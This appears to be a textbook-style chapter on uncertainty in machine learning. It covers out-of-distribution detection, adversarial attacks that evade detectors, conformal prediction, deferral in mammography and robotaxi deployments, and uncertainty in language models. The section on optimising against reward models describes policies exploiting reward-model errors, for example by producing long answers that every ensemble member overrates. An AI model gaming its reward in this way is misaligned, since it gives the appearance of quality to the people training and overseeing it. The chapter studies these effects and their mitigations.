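- **The classifier's outputs.** The simplest score is the softmax confidence in the top answer.
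- **Its internal features.** The detector measures how far the input's activations lie from those of the training examples.
- **A density model.** A second model learns the probability density p(x) of the training inputs, and the detector rejects inputs where p(x) is low.

A stricter threshold makes the detector reject more foreign inputs but also more familiar ones. Researchers often set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of familiar inputs, then report the share of foreign inputs it also accepts. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10 and showed it photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset. With softmax confidence as the score, the area under the curve (AUC) was 0.85, but at the 95% threshold the detector accepted 78% of the house numbers.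 If 100 of 10,000 inputs were house numbers, it would catch about 22 of them and wrongly reject 495 familiar pictures.

Training a classifier on some unrelated inputs can make it less confident on unfamiliar ones. *Machine Learning Safety* (Hendrycks, 2022) describes a method called Outlier Exposure, in which the developer collects unrelated inputs and trains the model to spread its probability evenly over the classes on them. A model trained this way to classify cats and dogs, with rhinos and telephones as the unrelated inputs, would also be less confident on emojis and aeroplanes.

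### Density models and distant inputs

A density model can assign higher density to unfamiliar inputs than to familiar ones, even though it seems suited to telling them apart because it learns directly which inputs are common. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) showed this in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* using Glow, a model that can compute p(x) exactly. They trained it on CIFAR-10's images of animals and vehicles and measured density in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a higher density. New CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.46 and images of house numbers averaged 2.39. Each image has 3,072 dimensions, so the model gave a typical house number a density about 2³³⁰⁰ times that of a typical CIFAR-10 image. A detector that rejected low-density inputs would therefore tend to reject CIFAR-10 images before house numbers.

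The same happened with two other kinds of density model and several other pairs of datasets. However, a model trained on house numbers did not rate CIFAR-10 pictures as more likely than house numbers. Nalisnick and colleagues traced the effect partly to variance, because house-number pictures vary less than CIFAR-10 pictures and lie near the middle of the range that CIFAR-10 covers, where the density is high. *Revealing the Distributional Vulnerability of Discriminators by Implicit Generators* (2021) summarises a later explanation, that simple images get high densities whatever they show, so a detector should correct for complexity.

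Samples are also not necessarily common where density is high. A sample of 3,072 independent numbers from a standard normal distribution has the highest density when every number is zero, but almost all such samples lie about 55 units (√3,072) from that point because there is so much more space further out. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) therefore proposes rejecting inputs whose density is unusually high or unusually low. This worked in many of the hard cases, but results for the same pair of datasets varied drastically between density models.

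Classifiers have a different problem, which is that they can become more confident as inputs move further from their training data. Many networks use the ReLU activation function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Such a network divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions and is linear within each. A straight line outwards from zero eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there on, the gap between the top two logits grows in proportion to distance. With two classes, a gap of 1 gives 73% confidence, and a gap of 10 gives 99.995%. Hein and colleagues proved that, under a very mild condition, confidence approaches 100% in almost every direction. Temperature scaling only delays this, since dividing the logits by 2 about doubles the distance at which the network reaches a given confidence.

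Real images cannot be arbitrarily far from the training data because pixel values have limits, so the theorem does not directly apply to them. The researchers tested valid images by scaling up random noise images until the network was 99.9% confident, which typically took a factor of 8 for CIFAR-10, and then moving the pixels back into the valid range. The network was still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of these images. Networks that compute their outputs from the distance to training examples give nearly equal probabilities to all classes when an input is far from the data, so the growing confidence is a property of the architecture.

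### Limits on what detectors can learn

In some settings, no method can learn to reliably detect inputs from outside the training distribution. Fang (2024) proves this in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* and gives a necessary condition for such detection to be learnable.

Such results are unsurprising for two reasons. If some unfamiliar inputs look exactly like familiar ones, a detector must treat both the same way and will be wrong about one group. Even if the two groups don't overlap, the best boundary between them depends on where the unfamiliar inputs lie, which the training data do not show.

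The theorems cover worst cases, so they are less discouraging in practice than they sound. Fang points out that some of their conditions may not hold in real applications, and gives other conditions under which detection is learnable. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) relaxes the requirement of uniform learnability, under which one amount of data must suffice for every problem of a given type. If the amount may depend on the particular problem, several of the negative results become positive. This is of limited help to developers, because nobody knows in advance how hard a particular problem is.

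### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

A developer may need to detect inputs the model will get wrong, rather than inputs that are unfamiliar. A slightly blurred photograph is outside the training distribution, but a good classifier still labels it correctly, and rejecting it wastes a correct answer. A classifier can also make a mistake on an ambiguous X-ray that is well within the training distribution. Unfamiliarity guarantees an error only when the input belongs to none of the model's classes, because every available answer is then wrong.

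*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that common detectors measure whether the features are atypical or the prediction unconfident, rather than whether the input is unfamiliar, and that this causes errors no choice of threshold can remove. Suppose a network has learned to tell cats from dogs by the shape of the muzzle. Given a fox with a doglike muzzle, it produces ordinary dog features and a confident answer. The features that would reveal the fox, such as its colour and tail, did not help to separate cats from dogs, so training did not encourage the network to learn them.

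This objection matters most if the aim is to detect foreign inputs. A developer who only wants to catch wrong answers can still use low confidence to flag familiar but ambiguous cases. However, neither kind of check catches the fox.

### Attacks on detectors and confidence

Adversarial examples look like familiar inputs, but the model gets them wrong. Researchers once hoped to detect them by the statistical traces an attack leaves. In 2017 Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined ten such detectors and defeated all of them. Some of the detectors used a second network, some examined the statistics of pixels or activations, and one measured how much the model's predictions varied under dropout.

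The attacks treated the detector as one more thing to optimise against. An attacker who knows the detector's score D can look for a change δ that minimises

loss for the chosen wrong label + c · D(x + δ)

where c sets how much weight evasion gets. If the attacker can compute gradients for both terms, the same search that fools the classifier also fools the detector. The dropout detector was the hardest to evade and forced the attacker to make larger changes, but these were still small. Several detectors that worked on handwritten digits also did much worse on colour photographs. As with the defences that Athalye and colleagues later broke, the original tests had mostly used attacks that took no account of the detector.

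*Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers* (2022) finds that a detector of unfamiliar inputs is highly unlikely to resist small pixel changes unless its training included attacks.

An attacker can also change a network's confidence without changing its answer. Suppose a network with two classes has a logit gap of 2, which gives a confidence of 88%, and an attacker can move the gap by at most 1.9. That is too little to change the answer, but enough to lower the confidence to 52% or raise it to 98%. In 2021 Ido Galil and Ran El-Yaniv built an attack that lowers confidence on right answers and raises it on wrong ones. Accuracy stays the same, but the network ends up more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. The attack also worked on deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout.

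A developer who monitors only accuracy would not notice such an attack. Certificates from randomised smoothing, in the form described earlier, would not prevent it either, because they guarantee only that the answer stays the same. Ensembles offer limited protection because adversarial examples often transfer between networks, so one change can mislead several members in the same direction.

### Training for low confidence under attack

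Adversarial training makes networks less confident, and studies of robust image classifiers have found them much less overconfident than ordinary networks, even on clean images. They are still not calibrated on all inputs. The network of Mądry and colleagues is right about twice as often on clean CIFAR-10 images as on attacked ones, but it was trained to change its output as little as possible between the two. To the extent that this training succeeds, the network's confidence will be similar on both and so cannot match both accuracies.

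Another approach is to train directly for low confidence. Hein and colleagues filled half of each training batch with blurred noise images and penalised the network's highest class probability on them. They then added an attacker. In *adversarial confidence enhanced training* (ACET), PGD changes each noise image by up to 0.3 per pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, to make the network as confident as possible, and the penalty applies to the result:

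classification loss + λ · average over noise z of [ max over u near z of log(highest class probability at u) ]

This objective has the same min-max form as adversarial training, but the attacker tries to cause false confidence instead of a wrong label. The table gives average confidence for networks trained on CIFAR-10, where the lowest possible value is 10%.

| Input | Ordinary training | Noise without an attacker | ACET |
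|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| House numbers | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| CIFAR-100 images | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |
| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Attacked noise | 100% | 98.5% | 11.2% |
| Attacked CIFAR-10 images | 100% | 100% | 63.3% |

Training on noise alone left the network almost fully confident on attacked noise, much as training with random changes fails to protect against adversarial ones. ACET fixed this without raising the error rate on ordinary images. It did not help with CIFAR-100, whose photographs resemble CIFAR-10's far more than noise does. ACET lowered confidence on attacked CIFAR-10 images, although it had never trained on any. Using confidence to tell them from clean images still gave an AUC of only 0.51, about the same as guessing. The theorem about distant inputs also still applies to ACET, which raised the typical scaling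 factor needed for 99.9% confidence from 8 to 45.

In *confidence-calibrated adversarial training*, which David Stutz, Matthias Hein and Bernt Schiele proposed in 2019, the network trains on attacked versions of real images, and the target depends on the size of the change. A clean image keeps its full label. As the change grows towards the limit ε, the target shifts from the correct label to an even spread over all classes, with the label keeping a share of

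(1 − ‖δ‖∞/ε)¹⁰

"Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training: Generalizing to Unseen Attacks" trains a network to be less confident as adversarial changes to an image grow. The training target mixes the correct label with a uniform guess across all classes, and the correct label's share falls to 0.1% when the change reaches half the size limit, ε. The system then rejects inputs with low confidence. Ordinary adversarial training does not cover changes larger than ε, but here low confidence at the limit can plausibly continue past it. The paper reports better protection against larger changes and against kinds of attack absent from training. The drawback is that the system rejects slightly altered images that a robust classifier might have classified correctly.

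### Optimising against a reward model

A *reward model* learns to score outputs, usually from people's choices between pairs of answers. Developers then use its scores to train another model, called the policy. This training is a search for outputs with high scores, and the reward model gives some outputs high scores by mistake. The search also moves the policy away from the kinds of answer that people compared. The reward model therefore has to score unfamiliar inputs that an optimiser has selected, even though nobody is attacking it.

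Choosing the highest-scoring answer is alone enough to make its score overestimate its quality. Suppose each answer's score is its true quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The best-scoring of 1,000 answers will have a score of about 4.6, and only half of that will be quality. The chosen answer is still better than average. But if large errors are more common than large differences in quality, the top score will be almost all error, and searching through more answers will not produce a better one.

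Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this at OpenAI in 2022. People's judgements are expensive, so they used a large reward model as the true standard and trained smaller ones to imitate it. They then optimised against the small models. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's distribution has moved from where it started. When they picked the best of n answers, the true score followed

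d(α − βd)

with α and β fitted to the data. It rises until d = α/(2β), then falls, and is back at its starting value when d has doubled again. The small model's own score keeps going up throughout, so it gives no warning. Larger reward models and more training data delayed the decline.

Developers can use an ensemble to lower the scores of doubtful outputs. They train several reward models and replace the single score with

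average score − λ · variance of the scores

or with the lowest score that any member gives. Suppose five members score one answer 4, 5, 5, 5 and 6, and another 1, 2, 8, 9 and 10. The second has the higher average, 6 against 5, but its variance is 14 against 0.4. With λ = 0.1, the first answer wins by 4.96 to 4.6, and on the lowest score it wins by 4 to 1.

Thomas Coste and colleagues tested both rules in 2023 with a setup like Gao's. For best-of-n selection, the rules practically eliminated the decline in the true score and improved the final result by up to 70%. With reinforcement learning, they reduced the decline, and adding a small penalty for distance from the original policy prevented it without reducing performance. These results rely on a large reward model to supply the true score, and that model may have fewer quirks than human judgement.

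If all five members score an answer 9 when it deserves 3, the variance is zero and the penalty disappears. In a study from the same year, Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles reduced this exploitation but did not eliminate it. Ensembles did better when their members came from separate pretraining runs than when they differed only in the final stage of training, presumably because their errors overlapped less. But the members had still learned from the same human comparisons. If the people making them tended to prefer longer answers, every member can learn to reward length, and the policy will find long answers that all the members score highly.

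## Using uncertainty to abstain, defer or act cautiously

An uncertainty estimate can prevent harm only if the system acts differently when the estimate is high. In the reward-model experiments, this meant lowering the score of an uncertain answer. A deployed system more often withholds its answer and passes the case to a person, so its developer has to decide how high the uncertainty must be before the system does this.

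### The cost rule

Suppose a wrong answer costs L, a right answer costs nothing, and withholding the answer costs c, perhaps because a doctor then has to look at the case. If the model is right with probability p, answering has an expected cost of (1 − p)L. This is less than c when

p > 1 − c/L

With c = 1 and L = 20, the model should answer only if it is more than 95% likely to be right. If the loss from an error, L, is 1,000 instead, the threshold rises to 99.9%.

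This is a form of Chow's rule, which dates from 1970. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that applying the rule does not require the exact probability. If the threshold is 80%, the decision is the same whether p is 88% or 96%. But *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that the rule is optimal only when the true probabilities are known, which is impossible in practice.

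Miscalibration does harm when it puts a case on the wrong side of the threshold for answering. Suppose withholding an answer carries a loss of c = 1 and a wrong answer carries a loss of L = 20, so the system answers only when its confidence is above 95%. If the model is right 85% of the time when its confidence is 96%, the system will give these answers at an average loss of 0.15 × 20 = 3, three times the loss from withholding them. If the model is instead underconfident, and is right 98% of the time when its confidence is 90%, the system will withhold answers at a loss of 1 each, although giving them would have led to an average loss of 0.4.

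Some errors do more harm than others. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) gives a general rule that accounts for this, in which the system finds the answer with the lowest expected loss and withholds it if that loss exceeds c, the loss assigned to abstaining. Suppose a scan has a 2% chance of showing cancer, and the assigned losses are 100 for a missed cancer, 5 for a false alarm and 1 for referring the scan to a doctor. Answering "healthy" has an expected loss of 2, and answering "cancer" has an expected loss of 4.9. Both exceed 1, so the doctor should see the scan, even though the model is 98% confident that the patient is healthy.

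### Selective prediction

Developers often cannot put numbers on these costs. In *selective prediction*, they instead choose a confidence threshold based on how many errors would remain. They sort labelled test cases by confidence, then plot the error rate among answered cases against the share of cases answered.

The model described earlier made 1,000 predictions. It was right on 510 of the 600 it made with high confidence and 240 of the 400 it made with low confidence. If it answers everything, 25% of its answers are wrong. If it answers only the 600 high-confidence cases, 15% are wrong. If its confidence scores ranked every right answer above every wrong one, it could answer 75% of cases without an error. If confidence were unrelated to correctness, the error rate would stay at about 25% however many cases the model declined to answer.

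Like the AUC, the curve depends only on how the model ranks the cases. It also describes only cases like those in the test set. Under distribution shift, a threshold that used to leave a 2% error rate can leave a much higher one.

### Conformal prediction

A model can also express doubt by giving several possible answers. *Split conformal prediction* produces a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. Following the procedure in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), a developer with 99 labelled calibration cases would do this:

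1. Train the model on other data.
2. Give each calibration case a score that is high when the model did badly. A simple choice is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right label.
3. Sort the 99 scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold. In general, with n cases and a target of 1 − α, the developer takes the score in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.
4. For a new case, score every possible label as if it were the right one, and keep those whose score is no higher than the threshold.

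Suppose the threshold is 0.8, so the set includes every label with a probability of at least 20%. If the model gives a picture 55% for "wolf", 35% for "husky" and 10% for "fox", the set contains "wolf" and "husky". If it gives "wolf" 97%, the set contains only "wolf". According to *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025), sets should ideally be no larger than necessary and grow with the model's uncertainty, so that their size is informative to the reader. When the model predicts a number, the same steps give a range of values. *A first application of split conformal prediction for dose prediction* (2026) applies these steps to radiation doses in cancer treatment.

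The guarantee is

P(the set contains the right answer) ≥ 1 − α

and the proof, which *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) restates, takes only a few lines. Put the new case's score, computed with its right label, among the 99 calibration scores. If the new case is like the others, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. For 90 of those ranks, it is no higher than the threshold, and the set contains the right label. The argument does not depend on the quality of the model, though a poor model will produce large sets.

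Here, "like the others" means that the cases are *exchangeable*, so shuffling their order does not change their joint probability. Random draws from one source are exchangeable, but last year's patients and this year's are not if the hospital has started to treat sicker people. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) describes exchangeability as the assumption that allows the model's measured performance on the calibration cases to carry over to future ones.

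The guarantee also holds only on average. If the prediction sets contain the right answer for 95% of cases in four fifths of the population and 70% in the remaining fifth, overall coverage is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%. This meets a 90% target, but patients in the smaller group face six times the error rate of the others. The developer can calibrate each group separately, but must know which groups matter and have at least nine calibration cases per group for a 90% target, or at least 99 for a 99% target. *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) treats the usual threshold as a regression with only a constant term, and extends the method so that the threshold can vary with features of the case.

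When data are not exchangeable, the guarantee weakens. *Split Conformal Prediction and Non-Exchangeable Data* (2022) proves a version in which the probability is at least 1 − α − η, where η is a penalty that must be small for the result to be useful. Developers who know how the mix of inputs has changed can give more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new ones. In 2021, Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed another method, which adjusts the target during use. For a 90% goal, the system raises its target by nine small steps after each miss and lowers it by one after each success, so the steps balance when one case in ten is a miss. This works only if the right answers arrive soon after the predictions, and the misses can still come in clusters.

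### Sending mammograms to radiologists

Some of the largest tests of whether a model can share work with people come from breast-cancer screening. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women at 12 German sites, where two radiologists read every examination. An AI system from the company Vara tagged 56.7% of the examinations as normal, flagged the 1.5% it scored as most suspicious for an alert, and left the rest unlabelled. Radiologists saw the alert only after they had judged an examination unsuspicious.

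Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the system and 5.7 without it, and they called back about the same number of women for further tests. The model also sorted the examinations well. In the AI group, radiologists found 20 cancers among the 154,891 examinations tagged as normal, or about one in 7,700, compared with one in 64 among the rest.

The first of these rates may be too low, because a cancer that the model and both radiologists missed would not count, and the tag gave radiologists a reason to look less closely. Their median reading time was 16 seconds for tagged examinations and 30 seconds for those with neither a tag nor an alert. In the group without AI support, radiologists found cancer in about one in 4,300 of the examinations that the model had classed as normal. The difference between the groups is based on only 45 cancers, and radiologists chose when to use the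 system, so it is weak evidence at most.

Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077 of them, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Nobody yet knows how many of the rejected alerts were right. More than half of the additional cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that may never become dangerous, so the benefit to patients is less certain than the detection rate suggests. Some members of the research team worked for Vara.

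A Swedish trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI, so radiologists could not choose when to use it. The model scored each examination from 1 to 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, report that screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without, while the share of healthy women correctly cleared was 98.5% in both groups. Cancers appeared between screenings in 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a difference small enough to be due to chance. An earlier analysis found that AI reduced reading work by 44%, according to ecancer.

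The Swedish model sent high-risk cases to a second reader, whether or not it was uncertain about them. This fits the general rule of weighing the consequences of each decision, since a missed cancer does far more harm than a second look. The model also helped radiologists find suspicious areas, so the trial cannot show how much of the improvement came from the way the reading was divided.

### Whether stated confidence improves decisions

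Deferral works best when the person's judgement is independent of the model's. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists who saw false risk estimates changed the patient's management to follow them in 19.4% of the cases that they had classified correctly.

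A confidence score might help people decide when to resist such suggestions, but the evidence for this is weak. Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, asked 28 clinicians to diagnose breast ultrasound images with help from a model that was 81% accurate. Low confidence scores made the clinicians slower and less likely to agree with the model. High scores increased their trust but led them to rely on the model too much, which lowered their diagnostic accuracy. The study was small, and the clinicians used the versions of the system in a particular order, so practice or tiredness may have affected the results.

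In a larger experiment, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026, *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions along with a language model's answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information, and the others saw an uncertainty score for the whole answer, for each step of the reasoning or for each word. None of these displays reliably improved people's accuracy. Scores for each word made people agree with the model more often, and scores for each step made them less likely to check the answer elsewhere. The researchers deliberately used ordinary scores, which are often overconfident about wrong answers, so better calibrated scores might have helped more.

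### The cost of frequent alarms

When a dangerous event is rare, most alarms are false even if the model is fairly accurate. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version of Epic's sepsis model, without local tuning, on 31,951 hospitalisations in the Boston area. Sepsis occurred in 3.3% of them. At the chosen threshold, the model caught 62% of these cases and wrongly flagged 12.4% of the hospitalisations without sepsis. At these rates, 1,000 hospitalisations would produce about 20 true alarms and 120 false ones.

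The model produces a new score every 15 minutes. When the researchers checked hourly whether an alarm was followed by sepsis within eight hours, the result was worse, with 24 false alarms for every true one. Hospitals often mute repeated alarms, so the researchers simulated silencing the model for eight hours after each alarm. This lowered the area under the curve from 0.62 to 0.53, close to guessing, probably because early false alarms silenced later alarms that came shortly before sepsis. The model ran in the background without showing staff its alarms, so the study did not measure how staff would react to them.

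*Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviews 48 studies of alerts, of which 30 found mainly negative effects, 14 positive and four mixed. Frequent false alarms interrupted staff and slowed their responses. Some staff ignored alarms, including ones that could have signalled that a patient was getting worse, and some switched them off.

The penalty for abstaining, c, is not fixed, because each extra alarm leaves staff less attention for the others. A threshold that looks right for one case may therefore be far too cautious for a whole ward.

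### When many systems ask at once

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests for confirmation created a backlog. Some cars waited so long for a reply that they added to the congestion, and Waymo suspended the service.

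Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He blamed an "operational management failure", because the company could not help so many cars at once. Suppose 100 cars each send one request an hour and each request takes a minute to handle. Two workers are enough. If one event makes every car send 12 requests an hour, the work needs 20 people, and with only two the backlog grows by 1,080 requests an hour. Staffing for the average number of requests fails because the same cause makes many systems uncertain at once.

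The event that makes cars ask for remote help may also cut them off from it. The blackout disrupted mobile networks as well as traffic lights, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Some stopped robotaxis blocked others, and Stanford CIS notes that clearing them might require moving particular cars first, which is hard if remote workers handle each car separately. Waymo responded by giving its cars information about power cuts so that they would need to ask for help less often.

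### Pessimistic agents

A classifier's answer to one case does not change the next case, but an agent's action can. One cautious policy is *pessimism*, where the agent chooses the action whose worst plausible outcome is best. Suppose a delivery robot has three models of its surroundings, all equally plausible, which predict these rewards:

| Action | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Worst |
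|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | 10 | 9 | −4 | 5 | −4 |
| Long route | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Stay put | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A pessimistic agent takes the long route instead of the short one chosen by an agent that maximises average reward. Giving an answer the lowest score it receives from any of several reward models applies the same principle.

The robot's choice depends on which models the developer counts as plausible. If the developer adds a fourth model in which the long route earns −1, the pessimistic robot stays put. With a large enough set of models, almost any action has a terrible outcome in at least one of them, and the robot never does anything useful. If the developer excludes unlikely models, the robot will ignore any disaster that only those models predict.

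### Asking for help

Agents usually learn by trying actions and observing the results. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) points out that this works only if every mistake can be repaired. Benjamin Plaut, a researcher at UC Berkeley, illustrates the problem with a choice between two unlabelled actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, so the agent cannot learn which is which without risking permanently low reward.

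A mentor who can demonstrate the right action removes this obstacle. In Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, the agent mostly follows a standard learning algorithm but asks the mentor when its situation is unlike any it has seen. Plaut and colleagues proved that, over T steps, such an agent can keep both the number of requests and the total reward it loses compared with the mentor growing more slowly than T. If requests grew like √T, for example, the agent would ask 100 times in 10,000 steps but only 1,000 times in a million. The bound on lost reward also limits irreparable mistakes, because an agent that fell into a permanently bad state early on would lose reward at every later step, and its loss would grow in proportion to T.

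The theorem assumes that what the agent learns in one situation carries over to others, but less reliably the less similar they are. It also assumes that the agent can measure this similarity perfectly, which Plaut calls unrealistic, and that the learning problem is simple enough in a technical sense. The theorem compares the agent only with its mentor, so the agent may repeat the mentor's mistakes.

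Recognising an unfamiliar situation was difficult even in a simple video game. In training, an agent learned to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the right-hand wall. The researchers then let the agent hand control to a mentor. Handing over when it had low confidence in its next action worked moderately well, as did handing over at random moments during play. An ensemble and another established detector of unfamiliar inputs did no better than deciding at random, at the start of each level, whether to hand over. Handing over at random moments helped partly because running to the wall did no harm, so the mentor's help was still useful when it came late.

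### Limits of caution

Some evidence suggests that an agent can be cautious and still useful. Plaut reports a test of 12 language models on 144 simulated tool-use tasks, in which a prompt told the agent to quit if it could not rule out negative consequences. On scales from 0 to 3, average safety rose by 0.40 and helpfulness fell by only 0.03. However, another language model assigned the scores, and the test did not compare the prompt with one that asked for safety without mentioning quitting.

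Agents without a mentor also don't have to refuse every unfamiliar task. Liaw and Plaut proved that an agent can learn when to act if abstaining always earns 0 and the reward for acting changes only gradually as situations become less familiar. For example, if acting earns 1 in a familiar situation and the reward can fall by at most 0.5 per unit of distance from it, acting within two units never earns less than abstaining. The agent can explore slightly beyond that distance with limited losses. But the theorem assumes that situations are drawn independently from one distribution and that the agent can always abstain safely.

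Many real systems have no such option. A surgical robot cannot safely stop halfway through an operation, and a car that stops on a railway crossing may be in more danger than one that drives on. In such cases, c is greater than L in the cost rule, so the threshold falls below zero and the system should act however uncertain it is. A stop that is safe for one car may also be dangerous for a city, because hundreds of stopped robotaxis could block streets in an earthquake or a fire, as Axios warns. The developer therefore has to prepare a safe fallback before the system meets an unfamiliar situation, for example by keeping the car off the crossing until its exit is clear.

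## Uncertainty in language models

An image classifier assigns a probability to each label on a fixed list, but a language model computes probabilities only for the next token and can word the same answer in thousands of ways. A developer who wants to withhold doubtful answers, following the rule in the previous section, therefore needs a way to estimate how likely the whole answer is to be true. The estimate can come from token probabilities, the model's stated confidence, agreement among several sampled answers, or the model's internal activations.

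### Token probabilities

The probability a language model gives an answer is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, each computed given the tokens before it. This product measures how likely the model is to write that exact text. Suppose a model asked for the capital of France writes "Paris" 40% of the time, "It's Paris" 30% of the time and "The capital is Paris" 25% of the time. No single wording has a probability above 40%, although 95% of the answers are right. Length also lowers the product, since twenty tokens at 95% each have a joint probability of 36%.

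A high probability can be just as misleading. If many people repeat a misconception online, a model trained on their text will give the false sentence a high probability.

The usual correction for length is to average the token probabilities. In *Probability Is Not Enough*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested two such averages on eight open models solving mathematics problems. Across four benchmarks, the two averages had expected calibration errors (ECEs) of 39% and 42%, which they attributed to overconfidence. These figures are hard to interpret. Qwen2.5-7B solved 76% of the problems in one benchmark, so overconfidence could produce an ECE of at most 24% on an ordinary sample, but the reported ECE is 45%.

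The comparison between methods is more useful. The researchers had a second model read the same reasoning and counted the tokens at which the two models' predictions differed sharply. Confidence starts at 95% and falls by 9 points for each such token, to a minimum of 5%. This reduced the average expected calibration error to 13%. They used a small validation set to choose the cut-off for a sharp difference for each model family, which may explain some of the method's advantage.

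### Stated confidence

Developers can also ask the model how sure it is. In *BAS*, Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, for an answer and a confidence between 0 and 1. Calibration depended strongly on the task. On MedQA, a multiple-choice medical test, DeepSeek-R1 answered 92% of questions correctly and had an ECE of 2.6%. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, it answered 30% correctly and had an ECE of 53%, and none of the twelve models had an ECE below 49%.

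Wu and colleagues also scored how useful each stated confidence, s, would be to people with different thresholds for trusting an answer. A right answer scores s and a wrong one scores s + ln(1 − s), so a wrong answer loses 0.3 points at 60% confidence and 3.6 at 99%. A model that always states zero confidence scores zero. On SimpleQA, Llama 3.3 70B scored −2.97 when they asked it for one answer, and −0.25 when they asked it for three candidates with a probability for each and kept the most likely.

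Using labelled questions to correct Llama's stated confidence reduced its ECE from 68% to 1.5%, but raised its score only to 0.02, barely better than abstaining from every question. The correction lowered the model's confidence to match its poor accuracy. It could not identify the right answers, because the original confidence differed little between right and wrong answers.

A related method, P(True), prompts the model to judge whether its own answer is true and uses the probability of the token "True" as the confidence.

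### Agreement among sampled answers

Since a language model's answers vary from one sample to the next, a developer can ask the same question several times and see whether they agree. *Semantic entropy* measures this agreement by meaning:

1. Sample several answers to the question, often ten.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other. A second model can make this judgement.
3. Compute the entropy of the groups.

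Suppose a doctor asks which protein a drug acts on. Seven of the ten answers name one protein in various wordings, two name another and one names a third. The semantic entropy is

−(0.7 log₂ 0.7 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1) = 0.36 + 0.46 + 0.33 ≈ 1.16 bits

Entropy computed over the meanings of ten answers would be zero if they all meant the same thing and 3.32 bits if they all meant different things. Entropy computed over exact texts would be 3.32 bits in both cases if no two answers had identical wording. The meaning-based calculation here only requires counting the answers with each meaning, so it also works for models whose token probabilities are unavailable.

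*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) tested how well semantic entropy and other uncertainty scores separated wrong answers from right ones, using five sets of questions and six open models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families. Semantic entropy had an average area under the curve (AUC) of 0.790, compared with 0.698 for P(True) and 0.691 for an entropy based on token probabilities. P(True) seemed to improve with model size, so its disadvantage may be smaller for today's models.

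The result depends on how the second model groups the answers. In one example, all the answers about a television launch were right, but some gave the exact date and others only the year. The method put them in separate groups and wrongly indicated uncertainty. Alexander Nikitin and colleagues later proposed measuring degrees of similarity between answers instead of sorting them into groups, and reported better results than with semantic entropy.

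### Probes of internal activations

A *probe* is a small classifier that predicts from a model's activations whether its answer is right. It needs labelled examples for training, but once trained it needs only one answer, so it takes far less compute to run than generating ten samples. Farquhar and colleagues trained a simple probe on the model's last hidden layer and found an average AUC of 0.687. The probe did worse on kinds of questions missing from its training data, whereas semantic entropy requires no training on labelled answers. Jannik Kossen and colleagues later combined the two approaches by training a probe to predict semantic entropy from a single answer.

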